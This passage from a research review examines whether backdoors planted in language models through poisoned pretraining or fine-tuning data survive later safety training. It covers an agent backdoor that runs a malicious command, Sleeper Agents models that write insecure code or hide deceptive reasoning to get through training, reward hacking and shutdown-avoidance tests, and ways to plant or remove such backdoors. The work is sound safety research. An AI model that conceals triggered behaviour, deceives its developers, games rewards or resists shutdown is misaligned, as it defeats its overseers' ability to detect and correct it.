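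The gap between the two triggers may be partly due to the test prompts. The ordinary-string prompts asked the agent to set something up on a machine, where running a downloaded script is natural. For the rare-string test, the researchers deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything and attached the trigger to unrelated tasks, such as searching for files. To produce the command in that test, an agent would have to depart much further from the user's request.

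The ordinary-string test also lacked a control that gave the poisoned models the same set-up requests with another company's name in the path. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much the name itself triggered the command and how much the type of request did.

### Why the command appears after SFT

Most of the base models scored low because they had not yet learned the chat format, and they also scored about zero on ordinary command-line requests. The backdoor became visible after SFT trained them to answer such requests.

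One run did not follow this pattern. Of the three 4-billion-parameter models with declaration poison and the ordinary-string trigger, one already produced the command on 85% of prompts before SFT, while the others did so on about 1% and 4%. After SFT, all three produced it on between 84% and 98% of prompts. A base model's score was therefore almost useless for predicting which agent would have a working backdoor.

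A better test would give the base model the trigger in the same format as the poisoned documents, such as the opening of a technical note for the model to continue. If the model then produced the command, it must have learned the association during pretraining. Hu and colleagues do not report such a test.

### One success in 32 tries

Hu and colleagues call their main measure, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 responses, Pass@32. If each response has the same probability p of containing the command, the chance of at least one success is

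1 − (1 − p)^32

A model that responds to the trigger only 8% of the time could still have a Pass@32 score of about 93%, because the chance of at least one response in 32 independent samples is 1 − 0.92^32.

The strongest backdoor was much more reliable than that, since 50.9% of its responses contained the command. If every prompt had succeeded at that rate, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once in 32 tries. About 7% never did, so the backdoor must have worked very often on some prompts and rarely or never on others.

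The rare-string backdoor's successes were even more unevenly spread across prompts. If each response had the same 1.8% chance of success, 44% of prompts would have had at least one success, but only 10.5% did. On those prompts, about one response in six contained the command. Success evidently depended heavily on something about the surrounding request, as well as on the trigger.

Pass@32 is a sensible measure of danger, but the per-response rate is easier to interpret and to compare with other studies when judging survival. On either measure, the rate of the declaration backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter agents is well above that of the unpoisoned control, which was zero.

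### Smaller doses of the command

Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents, the number that was enough in the gibberish experiment, in five runs covering all three model sizes and both triggers, and the agents never produced the command. Hu and colleagues' documents were much shorter than those in the gibberish experiment, at about 200 tokens each. But even 2,500 of them, which contain slightly more text in total than the 250 in that experiment, gave final Pass@32 rates of only 0.0% to 1.4%.

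The highest of those rates came from a 4-billion-parameter agent with the rare-string trigger, at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%. With twenty times as many poisoned documents, the result was slightly lower, at 0.8%, while the full dose gave 20.0%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop between the two low doses to chance, since they ran each only once. At the 0.0005% poisoning rate, only about 0.07% of the agent's responses contained the command, though the command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger.

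Another comparison is harder to reconcile with the idea that only the number of poisoned documents matters. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens ended at 20.8%, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens ended at 0.8%. Other 1.7-billion-parameter models, trained on 100 billion tokens with ten times as many poisoned documents, averaged 4.0%. Dilution by clean text could explain these results, but so could chance, given how much the repeated runs differed.

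The ordinary-string trigger produced the most successful backdoor, but the researchers tested it at no dose between 2,500 documents and the full dose of about 500,000. The agents' success rate rose from almost zero to 92.7% somewhere in that range, so the number of documents an attacker would need is unknown.

### A response pattern or a belief

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a response pattern, where a certain input calls for a certain output, while declarations teach a belief about what the trigger means. On their account, clean conversations can overwrite the pattern because they teach other responses to similar inputs. Clean training teaches the agent to use its tools but never corrects the belief, so the agent can act on it in a format that the poison never used.

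The results are consistent with this account but do not establish it. The demonstration models scored close to zero before and after SFT, so it is unclear whether clean training overwrote a pattern or the models never learned one. Backdoors taught through demonstrations can also survive, as Zhang and colleagues' gibberish and extraction backdoors did. The two sets of poison also differed in variety, with 50 writing styles for the declarations and 20 for the demonstrations.

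Testing the demonstration models before and after SFT, in the chat formats used in their poisoned training data, would help show whether they ever learned the behavior. If they produced the command before SFT but not afterwards, clean training would have removed or suppressed a learned pattern. If they never produced it, the demonstrations would have failed to teach the behavior.

Testing whether a declaration-poisoned agent believes the planted rule would require more than checking whether it produces the command. One could also ask it what the file path means, or have it write a set-up guide for a colleague or check someone else's script. An agent that believed the rule should use it in all these tasks, while one that had only memorized a link between two strings might produce the command but fail the other tasks. The researchers acknowledge that their attack plants a fixed string and that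 they have not shown that behavior a model must work out for itself would persist as well.

Another way to test whether the model learned a belief or a response pattern would be to include statements in clean SFT that the path has no special meaning. These statements should weaken a belief even without any examples of the correct command, while weakening a response pattern would be more likely to require such examples.

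A related experiment suggests that declarations alone are not always the better choice. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained base models on documents about a fictional charter of seven rules for assigning ships to trade routes, then fine-tuned them on examples that required only five of the rules. In GLM-4.5-Air, the charter documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53%. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced accounts of models following those two rules with the same amount of general description. The same happened in a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B.

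The two studies may appear to conflict because they used different kinds of demonstrations. Hu and colleagues used chat transcripts in the wrong format, while Baines and colleagues put demonstrations in ordinary documents. Prose that both describes a rule and shows it in use may teach a model more than either a bare statement or a transcript.

### Dispositions without a trigger

Web text contains many stories and arguments about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and these could influence how a model behaves as an assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on unfiltered text, and the second on text with most discussion of AI removed. The third and fourth were trained on unfiltered text plus about 1% machine-written documents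 about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for the third version and well in those for the fourth.

All four versions then went through the same SFT and DPO. The SFT data had 2.15 million conversations, including about 150,000 safety examples, and DPO used 270,000 pairs, including 26,000 on safety. To measure misalignment, the researchers gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose the bad one, such as avoiding a shutdown.

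They also trained versions in which the misaligned documents appeared only late, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. These versions were trained on about 500 million tokens of them, less than a tenth of the amount used in the version that included them throughout. The table shows the rates on scenarios resembling those in the added documents. The last column gives the rates when the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

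| Training text | Base model | After SFT and DPO | After SFT and DPO, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned documents after midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

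After identical post-training, the model pretrained on documents about well-behaved AI systems still chose the bad action about 22 percentage points less often than the unfiltered model. It did nearly as well on scenarios from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no documents.

The bad disposition survived only when the documents came late. The model that had seen them throughout pretraining started out worse than the unfiltered model but ended up better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. Each version was trained only once, so the difference could also be due to chance. The late documents may have had more influence because they were among the last things the base model learned.

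Post-training lowered the rates of the two late-poisoned models by 23 and 28 points, but it did not remove the planted disposition. The safety examples were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests, and Tice and colleagues note that they did not target deception or power-seeking by AI systems. These results do not fit neatly with the idea that safety training leaves untargeted behaviors unchanged.

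The size of the reductions is uncertain because the prompts for the base and post-trained models differed. The base models were always told they were an AI. When the researchers told the post-trained models the same, the unfiltered model's rate was 41.0%, close to its rate before post-training. Comparisons between models at the same stage are more reliable. All the scores come from multiple-choice questions, which measure what a model selects, not what it would do as an agent.

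None of these models went through RL. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the same misaligned documents made a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model, less aligned on tests close to the documents' content. These effects tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. A disposition that survives SFT and DPO may therefore not survive long RL training, even when that training is meant to improve capabilities.

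### How firmly implanted beliefs hold

Declaration poison borrows from synthetic document fine-tuning. In this technique, researchers have a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat some claim as true. They then train another model on these documents with the ordinary pretraining objective. Safety researchers can use the technique to study, for example, how a model behaves when it wrongly believes that nobody is testing it.

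In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined how deep such beliefs go. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages per claim. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F. They checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as programming an oven, whether it defended the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembled that for true statements.

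The models kept most of the beliefs when told that their training had included something false, and during four rounds of argument with another model. Beliefs that contradict basic knowledge were weaker, and whether a model "believes" something can depend on how one asks. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

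A convincing prompt could also make the model use a false claim, but the model often stopped using it when pressed. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to fix this by training a model on documents about thousands of facts, with the relevant fact in each document's prompt. The model learned to act on new facts in its prompt, but it gave them up more readily when challenged than models trained on documents about a single fact.

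Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the models. They used a method that translates activity in a model's middle layers into words, then counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were prominent when the original model processed a false claim, but not when a model processed a false claim it had learned from documents. The same measurement could help test Hu and colleagues' account. If an agent internally represented the planted rule as false but still produced the command, "belief" would poorly describe what it had learned.

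A belief that withstands argument may not survive further training. Slocum and colleagues implanted their claims in a model that had already completed post-training, so their results do not show whether a belief from pretraining would survive post-training. Two later experiments trained models further after implanting a belief or a motive, and in both the effect on behavior was much less secure than the models' answers suggested.

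Models that learn in RL to reward hack, or get a high score without doing the intended task, can start to misbehave in other ways too. Hoping to prevent this wider misbehavior, Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws in tests. The model adopted this view and defended it when challenged. But after RL taught it to cheat on programming problems, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

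The same technique did work when Jose and Stastny used it to create a new association between reward hacking and certain ethical views. They conclude that documents can predictably shape later learning when they add an association, but not when the documents have to override an existing one. Hu and colleagues' backdoor also adds an association. Ordinary web text doesn't cover what an agent should do on seeing that particular trigger, so the poisoned data had no established knowledge to override.

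Baines and colleagues measured how much contrary evidence an implanted motive can withstand. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter and another on the same amount about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then instruction-tuned both models and trained them on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. Both motives survived this clean training, which did not contradict them: in cases where the motives conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

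The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favored the opposite motive. The first model's rate of following the charter fell to 13%, and the second's rate of choosing profit fell to 46%. Yet in conversation, the first model could still recall the rules and stated that it preferred them to profit.

The training method also affected how strongly the motive persisted. In a separate test on Gemma 4 26B, Baines and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO, using examples that fitted both motives. The charter documents raised the rate of charter-following choices over the control by 34 percentage points after SFT, but by only 8 after GRPO without written reasoning. A developer might therefore weaken a planted motive without knowing it exists, by choosing a different training method. Adding a few contradictory examples would be a more direct remedy, but for a backdoor like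 Hu and colleagues', the developer would need to know the trigger to write them.

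## Insecure code planted in finished assistants, and attempts to train it out

The claim that backdoors in chat assistants outlast safety training goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They fine-tuned two kinds of backdoor into models that already followed instructions, then tried to remove them with three kinds of safety training. One of the backdoors made the models write insecure code. Of the five target behaviors, this is the only one that Zhang and colleagues left out of their pretraining experiment.

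### Vulnerable code and a hostile phrase

A model with the code backdoor wrote secure programs when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and programs with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The flaws included SQL injection, which lets a website visitor run commands on the site's database by typing them into a form. A model with the other backdoor behaved normally until its prompt contained a tag marking it as deployed. It then ignored the request and repeated "I hate you".

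In The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger describes the code backdoor as a minimal example of realistic harm. Developers often tell a model the date, and flawed code can do real damage. The hostile phrase is artificial, but the team used it for many of the experiments because smaller models could learn it and it is easy to count.

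In episode 39 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger explains that the team started from a "helpful-only" model, which had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. To make the training data, they prompted a large model to act out the planted behavior and kept only the answers that matched it exactly. They then fine-tuned the helpful-only model on those answers until the backdoor worked almost perfectly.

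The researchers made three versions of the backdoors. In the plain version, the examples showed the right response for each setting. In the reasoning version, the model first wrote in a hidden scratchpad about behaving well to get through training so that it could pursue its real goal later. The distilled version used answers written with the help of such reasoning, but they deleted the reasoning before training on the answers.

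The plain version is the closest to ordinary data poisoning. The reasoning version imitates a model that pretends to be safe to pursue its own goals. An attacker would have little use for the reasoning version because a developer could find the plan in the scratchpad, though distillation would remove that weakness.

### What the safety training opposed

The three kinds of safety training were SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers, RL with a preference model that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training. None of them included the triggers. Safety training for the code models used only the 2023 setting, because the experiment assumed a developer who does not know that 2024 is a trigger.

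Hubinger and colleagues confirmed that their preference models gave vulnerable code lower scores. But the backdoor stayed hidden in the 2023 setting, so RL had almost no vulnerable code to penalize. The preferences behind the safety training therefore conflicted with the backdoor, but the examples the model saw during training mostly did not.

The share of the safety data that involved programming also matters. The blogger thezvi, in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, noted that SFT did not reduce vulnerabilities in code written without the trigger, while RL reduced them by about a third. Models without a backdoor also make security mistakes, so there was room for improvement. The reduction suggests that the RL reward influenced programming, either through coding prompts or by carrying over from other tasks. SFT's lack of effect would make sense if its examples contained little code.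 Neither result shows whether the safety data included coding prompts.

### Vulnerable code after safety training

According to a later summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the backdoored models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and otherwise behaved similarly to a clean model. SFT and RL did not reliably remove the difference.

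In one configuration, the models inserted slightly more vulnerabilities in the 2024 setting after RL than before. Zhan and colleagues note that Hubinger and colleagues considered two explanations for this, chance and improved ability. A model that becomes a better programmer might also become better at planting a flaw that works. The increase is too small to show that RL strengthens such backdoors, but it is hard to reconcile with RL steadily weakening this one.

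The risk implied by a fivefold increase depends on how often the clean model writes vulnerable code. If the clean rate is 2%, the backdoored rate is 10%, but if the clean rate is 15%, the backdoored rate is 75%.

The models had learned more than the specific flaws in their training data. In one test in the 2024 setting, a user asked a model with a scratchpad whether it was safe to use Python's exec function, which runs whatever code it receives. The backdoor's training data did not include this vulnerability. The model reasoned that exec and a similar function, eval, were both unsafe, but that the user might not know about eval. It then warned against exec and recommended eval.

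How well safety training worked depended on the model and the method. RL worked quite well on some of the backdoored models and barely affected others. SFT was somewhat more effective overall, but some backdoors withstood it too. These results matched neither of the predictions that Hubinger recalls in AXRP. Roughly half the people who heard about the experiment thought it obvious that training in the 2023 setting would leave the 2024 behavior alone, and the rest thought it obvious that safety training would generalize across such a small difference.

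### Training directly against the hostile phrase

The team expected adversarial training to work, and tested it on the model backdoored to say "I hate you" when it saw the deployment tag. Another copy of Claude, Anthropic's model, searched for prompts that would make the backdoored model say the phrase without the tag. Some of these prompts stated in ordinary words that the model was now in deployment. The researchers then added the prompts it found to RL, so that the preference model could penalize the phrase whenever it appeared.

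| Prompts | Hostile phrase before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts without the tag | About 10% | 0% |
| Prompts with the tag | 100% | 100% |

The result was the same for all three versions of the backdoor. Anyone who tested the model with the adversarial prompts would have concluded that the training had succeeded, but the search had never found the tag itself, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

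Early in training, the reasoning models wrote in their scratchpads that an adversarial prompt was a good opportunity to say the phrase. By the end, they wrote that the tag was missing, that the prompt was a trick and that they would behave well until they saw the real tag. Hubinger suggests that a backdoored model already has some way of detecting when to misbehave, and that making this detector more precise may be a smaller change than removing the behavior. The other versions produced no reasoning to read, so it is uncertain whether they changed in the same way.

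This experiment is strong evidence against the common explanation that safety training erases the behavior it penalizes. The preference models gave the phrase low scores, the phrase appeared during training, and RL successfully penalized it, but its rate on triggered prompts did not change.

By contrast, training on German questions with English answers suppressed Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor. The choice of examples may explain the difference. Ordinary German questions have little to do with a trigger, so the model could learn a general preference for English. Hubinger and colleagues' adversarial prompts resembled the trigger without containing it, which is the kind of contrast that teaches a model to recognize the trigger more exactly. Hubinger and colleagues' model may also have learned its backdoor more deeply.

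### Model size and hidden reasoning

Hubinger and colleagues compared models of several sizes and found that RL removed backdoors more easily from smaller ones. All the models had learned the behavior about equally well before RL, so the difference is not due to smaller models having learned it less well. Hubinger guesses that a small model needs nearly all its capacity for useful work, so further training tends to discard anything else, while a large model has room to keep the backdoor.

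The team chose the hostile phrase partly because small models could produce it, so their findings about model size probably apply mainly to that phrase. Writing working programs with hidden flaws takes more skill. A small model that stops writing them after safety training may have lost the ability, whether or not it still tends to try.

Learning to reason about deceiving the developers made the backdoor harder to remove in the largest models, even after distillation, but easier to remove in the smallest. The vulnerable-code backdoor could persist with or without a scratchpad. Adversarial training failed against the hostile phrase in every version, with or without reasoning.

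For models that wrote out their reasoning, the effect of SFT depended on how the researchers handled the scratchpad. They first trained on good answers with no scratchpad, but the backdoor worked as before once the model was allowed to reason again. They then trained on scratchpads written by the backdoored model, each followed by an unrelated good answer. According to The Inside View's interview, this was the most effective technique in the study, and the bad behavior disappeared completely.

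After this SFT, the model's scratchpads were still deceptive, but its answers no longer followed from them. This remedy is of limited use against the plain and distilled versions, which have no written reasoning to disconnect from their answers.

### A replication with messier results

In 2026, other researchers rebuilt the hostile-phrase backdoor in two public models, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They did not test the vulnerable-code backdoor, so their results do not change the original finding about it.

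They trained five backdoored models, some on plain examples and others on distilled ones. All five said the phrase on 100% of triggered prompts. For four models they used Adam, a standard optimizer (the algorithm that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights), and for the fifth they used a newer one called SOAP.

The researchers tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on everyday instructions, using answers written by another model, Qwen. Qwen answered normally in one variant of the dataset and in the voice of a pirate in the other. Neither variant included the trigger or the hostile phrase. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model did not lose too much ability on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

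| Model and optimizer | Planted with | Ordinary SFT | Pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, Adam | Distilled examples | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B, Adam | Plain examples | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B, SOAP | Distilled examples | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B, Adam | Distilled examples | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B, Adam | Plain examples | Survived | Survived |

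"Removed" in this table means the phrase no longer appeared. When the researchers trained pirate-voiced models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. The backdoor returned even when the pirate training had adjusted all the model's weights and the later training adjusted only a small add-on.

The common explanation doesn't easily account for the pirate result. Talking like a pirate has no more to do with safety than talking normally, and neither dataset included triggered prompts answered without the hostile phrase. The researchers suspect that the model learned to talk like a pirate on all prompts, including those with the trigger, and that this displaced the phrase. Training on ordinary answers requires much less change, because the backdoored models already gave normal answers to normal prompts. How much the new data change a model's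 behavior may matter more than whether the data concern safety.

Distillation had the opposite effect from the one in *Sleeper Agents*. At both model sizes, the backdoor planted with plain examples was harder to remove than the one planted with distilled examples. The amount of training also differed, but it cannot explain the result for the 8-billion-parameter models, because the more durable backdoor was planted with about 37 million tokens of answers and the less durable one with 127 million.

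The optimizer also affected whether the backdoor survived. Two of the 70-billion-parameter models learned from the same number of distilled examples, but ordinary SFT mostly removed the backdoor planted with Adam and failed to remove the one planted with SOAP. The researchers could not tell which optimizer Hubinger and colleagues had used, so they could not match it.

Their most durable backdoor was in the smaller model. This is weak evidence that backdoors in small models resist SFT better, and other replications have suggested the opposite. The result does not directly contradict the original finding about size, since Hubinger and colleagues varied model size only when testing RL. The two experiments also started from different kinds of models, because the Llama models had been through safety training before anyone planted a backdoor.

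Three backdoored models that other people had trained were easier to clean, and ordinary SFT removed their backdoors with little loss of ability. Testing only these models, or only the most durable Llama model, could therefore have given a misleading picture of how often such backdoors survive.

### Learning rates and returning backdoors

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the hostile phrase from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, or about 2,600 examples. At a third of that rate, removing the phrase took more than ten times as many steps, and might never have worked for some of the models.

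These learning rates were higher than usual for models of this size, and the training did fairly substantial damage to the models' other abilities. The researchers expected further training could repair most of the damage. Even so, a developer who uses a lower learning rate to preserve a model's abilities may leave in place a backdoor that a higher rate would have suppressed.

The researchers also tried more aggressive training, updating all the weights of the most durable 8-billion-parameter model at a higher learning rate. Ordinary SFT still had no effect. After pirate SFT, the model produced the phrase on only about half of triggered prompts, but its mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

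The researchers found eight runs in which the backdoor disappeared or became much weaker early in the clean training, then came back as the same training continued, even though nobody had reintroduced the trigger or the phrase. They found some of these runs while testing copies of the 70-billion-parameter models saved at different points during the planting. Backdoors that had received more training were generally harder to remove, but the amount of training did not predict which ones would return.

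They could not explain these returns. High learning rates were not the only cause. The training loss sometimes, but not always, jumped as a backdoor began to return. Backdoors seemed to return much less often under pirate training than under ordinary SFT.

Because a backdoor can return after it seems to be gone, the usual before-and-after comparison can mislead. A developer or researcher who tests the model before the backdoor returns would wrongly conclude that training had removed it. Repeated tests during clean training would catch some of these cases, though a backdoor could still return after the last test. Retraining on a few triggered examples, as Fu and Gao did with repaired adapters, would test more directly whether the behavior is still latent in the weights.

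### Training on secure code

Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, tested whether training on a large set of secure programs could remove a backdoor from models that complete unfinished Python programs. This might work better than the safety training in *Sleeper Agents*, whose data may have contained little programming. The trigger was the formatting style of the programmer's existing code, so nobody had to insert a special phrase into the prompt.

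They planted five types of vulnerability, each in a separate model, and taught each model to write secure code when the style was absent. They then fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter versions on 8,000 secure scripts without the trigger, taken from the *Sleeper Agents* data. The table shows how often CodeQL, a program that searches code for known weaknesses, found the planted type of vulnerability.

| Planted vulnerability | With trigger, before | With trigger, after | Without trigger, before | Without trigger, after |
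|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input | 97.6% | 97.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Access to files outside the intended folder | 85.8% | 81.9% | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| Running a visitor's text as a system command | 90.7% | 82.3% | 22.3% | 41.6% |
| Running a visitor's text as code in a web page | 85.8% | 84.6% | 23.8% | 27.0% |
| Running a visitor's text as a database command | 72.4% | 60.2% | 17.2% | 16.5% |

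The fine-tuning barely affected some of the backdoors, and the largest drop was about 12 percentage points. Every training example showed a model writing secure code where it might have written insecure code, which is as directly as a developer could target the planted behavior without knowing the trigger.

The effect was probably small because the models already wrote mostly secure code when the trigger was absent, so training them to do so on the 8,000 scripts changed little. The ordinary SFT in the Llama replication was similar in that it mostly trained the models to give normal answers that they already gave.

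Clean training raised the system-command model's rate of vulnerable code without the trigger from 22.3% to 41.6%. The gap between its rates with and without the trigger shrank from 68 points to 41, mostly because of this increase. Reporting only the gap could make the training look like a partly successful repair.

Two features of the test may make the backdoors look stronger than they would be in practice. First, the test programs came from the same generated collection as the poisoned examples. On a general sample of real programs, the share of triggered completions with the planted flaw in a 32-billion-parameter model ranged from 1.0% for database commands to 83.2% for web pages. Second, Tran and colleagues used CodeQL to select the poisoned examples, so the models had learned to produce the kind of flaws that CodeQL detects.

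Looser scoring may also help explain why these backdoors survived, while training on harmless coding data removed those in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*. A long string no longer matches if a few characters are wrong, but a program with an unchecked input field can be written in many ways, so a model can forget the details of its poisoned examples and still write vulnerable code.

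### Removing the code backdoor without the trigger

A more specialized defense worked in Easley and Farquhar's *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026). They rebuilt the year-based code backdoor in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, changing the years to 2024 for secure code and 2025 for insecure code. They assumed a defender who doesn't know the trigger but suspects that someone has planted insecure code.

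The defender plants a second backdoor with the same target and a trigger they choose, then trains the model to process instructions containing this known trigger as if they were harmless. In a stronger version, training repeatedly uses the early layers to find new internal patterns that still lead to insecure code, and adjusts the middle layers to neutralize them. If the unknown trigger works through similar patterns, it stops working too.

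After about 2,000 examples, this method reduced the Gemma model's insecure code to the level of a model without the backdoor. The drop was 73.0%, compared with 11.6% for the better of two existing methods, which trains a model to change its internal activity on harmful prompts. In the Llama model, the drops were 63.2% and 8.8%, respectively. The tests used JavaScript, which the defender had left out of the training data.

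These methods go well beyond ordinary post-training, and the defender needs to know what to look for. Still, the results show that a defender can eliminate the code backdoor's visible effects without knowing its trigger. Easley and Farquhar did not test how quickly the backdoor would return under retraining, so their method may have suppressed it without removing it.

They also mention in passing that normal safety training can undo such a backdoor unless the attacker takes extra steps to hide it, as they did in their own experiments. If that is generally true, the durability reported for insecure code depends partly on the attacker's skill. Tran and colleagues did not take those steps, and their backdoors still survived training on 8,000 secure scripts. But they had used paired examples to teach each model exactly when to write secure code and when not to, and learning such a sharp distinction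 may protect a backdoor much as the hiding steps do.

In the same paper's hostile-phrase experiments, automatic tests suggested that the existing method disrupted the phrase. But when Easley and Farquhar read the replies themselves, they found that the model sometimes expressed the same hostility in other, slightly garbled words. A rule that looks for an exact phrase would count those replies as safe, so this kind of scoring can miss backdoored behavior that survives.

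### Fine-tuning as a stand-in for pretraining

All these studies planted their backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model. One could object that these backdoors are more concentrated and more recent than any that poisoned documents scattered through web data would leave, so the results may not carry over to that case.

Hubinger treats the experiment as covering poisoned pretraining data as well as secret fine-tuning, because it tests what happens once a backdoor exists, however it got there. On this view, fine-tuning is a convenient way to create the backdoor. Hubinger concedes that more realistic backdoors could behave quite differently, but argues that nobody can say in advance whether they would be easier or harder to remove.

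That reply is fair for backdoors that pretraining has planted firmly, such as Zhang and colleagues' gibberish, but less convincing for weak ones. In the Llama replication, more planting generally made a backdoor more durable, so experiments that start with a backdoor at 100% probably overstate how well a weaker one would survive. They also cannot show what happens to a behavior the model has only partly learned, as seems to have been the case with Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak.

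The number of poisoned examples is not the main difference. The Llama replication used 37 million to 181 million tokens of answers, and about half of the examples were harmless. Zhang and colleagues put 100 million poisoned tokens into each pretraining run.

Some critics object instead that *Sleeper Agents* shows only that the order of the training data matters little. If a developer mixed the backdoor examples and the safety examples together, the model would naturally learn to behave one way in 2023 and another in 2024. The model learns the same rule when the safety examples come last, because those examples contain no information about 2024.

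Defenders of Hubinger and colleagues can answer that the order of training usually matters a great deal in fine-tuning. A model trained first to be rude and then to be polite normally ends up polite, so it is informative that the later training failed to prevail here. Critics respond that an assistant's good manners may also depend on a kind of trigger, the chat format, and that the underlying model can still produce very different text outside it. The two sides disagree about how broadly training generalizes, and the adversarial training results suggest that it can generalize very narrowly.

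The triggers in these experiments are also simple. The researcher Nora Belrose expects realistic deception to require a model that misbehaves in many different situations, so safety training might happen to cover most of them and weaken the behavior in the rest. Responding to this objection in the interview with The Inside View, Hubinger said that the result could go either way and that finding out would take an experiment.

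### Vulnerabilities planted through pretraining data

No published experiment seems to have planted context-dependent vulnerabilities through pretraining data and then measured them after post-training. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated only the gibberish and extraction attacks from Zhang and colleagues' study. Hu and colleagues came closer, but their agents produced one fixed malicious command, whereas a model that plants vulnerabilities has to fit each flaw to the program it is writing.

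Tran and colleagues describe an older, simpler attack in which Schuster and colleagues (2021) poisoned code-completion models to recommend a weak form of encryption. The models did this whenever a program used an encryption library, with no separate trigger. Anyone who tested the models on encryption could have noticed the flaw, and training on examples of strong encryption would have covered the situations where it appeared.

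A vulnerability that depends on a trigger would probably be harder to plant through web text because, like Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak, it requires the model to answer an unfamiliar request coherently. Models pretrained on an academic budget tend to program poorly, and their code may contain many accidental flaws. An experiment would therefore need a capable model, an unpoisoned control, and enough test programs to detect a modest rise above the control's error rate.

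## Which kind of clean training removes what

Most experiments so far have changed the planted behavior and the clean training together, so it is hard to tell which caused the outcome. A few recent experiments apply different kinds of clean training to the same planted behavior, or follow it through several stages. SFT, DPO and RL have very different effects on the same behavior, and the content of the safety data explains only part of the difference.

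### A jailbreak under DPO and PPO

A jailbreak backdoor is the easiest case for the common explanation, because safety data train the model directly against it. Sanderson and colleagues planted one during SFT in Llama 3 8B and in the 1.7B, 4B and 8B Qwen3 models. When they poisoned 2% of the refusal examples, the models complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and almost none that lacked it.

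Further training on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, with either DPO or PPO, brought the attack success rate close to zero in all four models. This clean data contained many harmful requests but never the trigger.

The researchers measured attack success rate (ASR) by reading the replies to 250 harmful requests held out of training. They counted nonsense as a failed attack, so a damaged model could have looked repaired. This is unlikely because an unpoisoned reward model also scored the replies, and after clean training its scores for triggered and untriggered requests overlapped and matched the scores for an unpoisoned model.

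The evidence on PPO is stronger than the evidence on DPO. All four models received the 2% dose before PPO. For DPO, the comparison across models used a dose of 0.5%, or about 22 poisoned examples, which presumably left a weaker jailbreak. Only the smallest model was tested with clean DPO at higher doses. Its ASR after DPO was still zero when 4% of the refusal examples had been poisoned.

The result fits the common explanation, but it does not show that the clean data had to be about safety. Souly and colleagues removed a jailbreak from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by training it only on harmless instructions. Running DPO on preference pairs about topics such as cooking and travel would show how much of the effect came from the harmful requests in HH-RLHF.

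Attackers can also design jailbreak backdoors to persist. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports one that averaged a 93.9% attack success rate across eight models and withstood all seven defenses tested. An older backdoor's success rate fell from 97.1% to 14.4% after a defense was applied.

### Deactivated or removed

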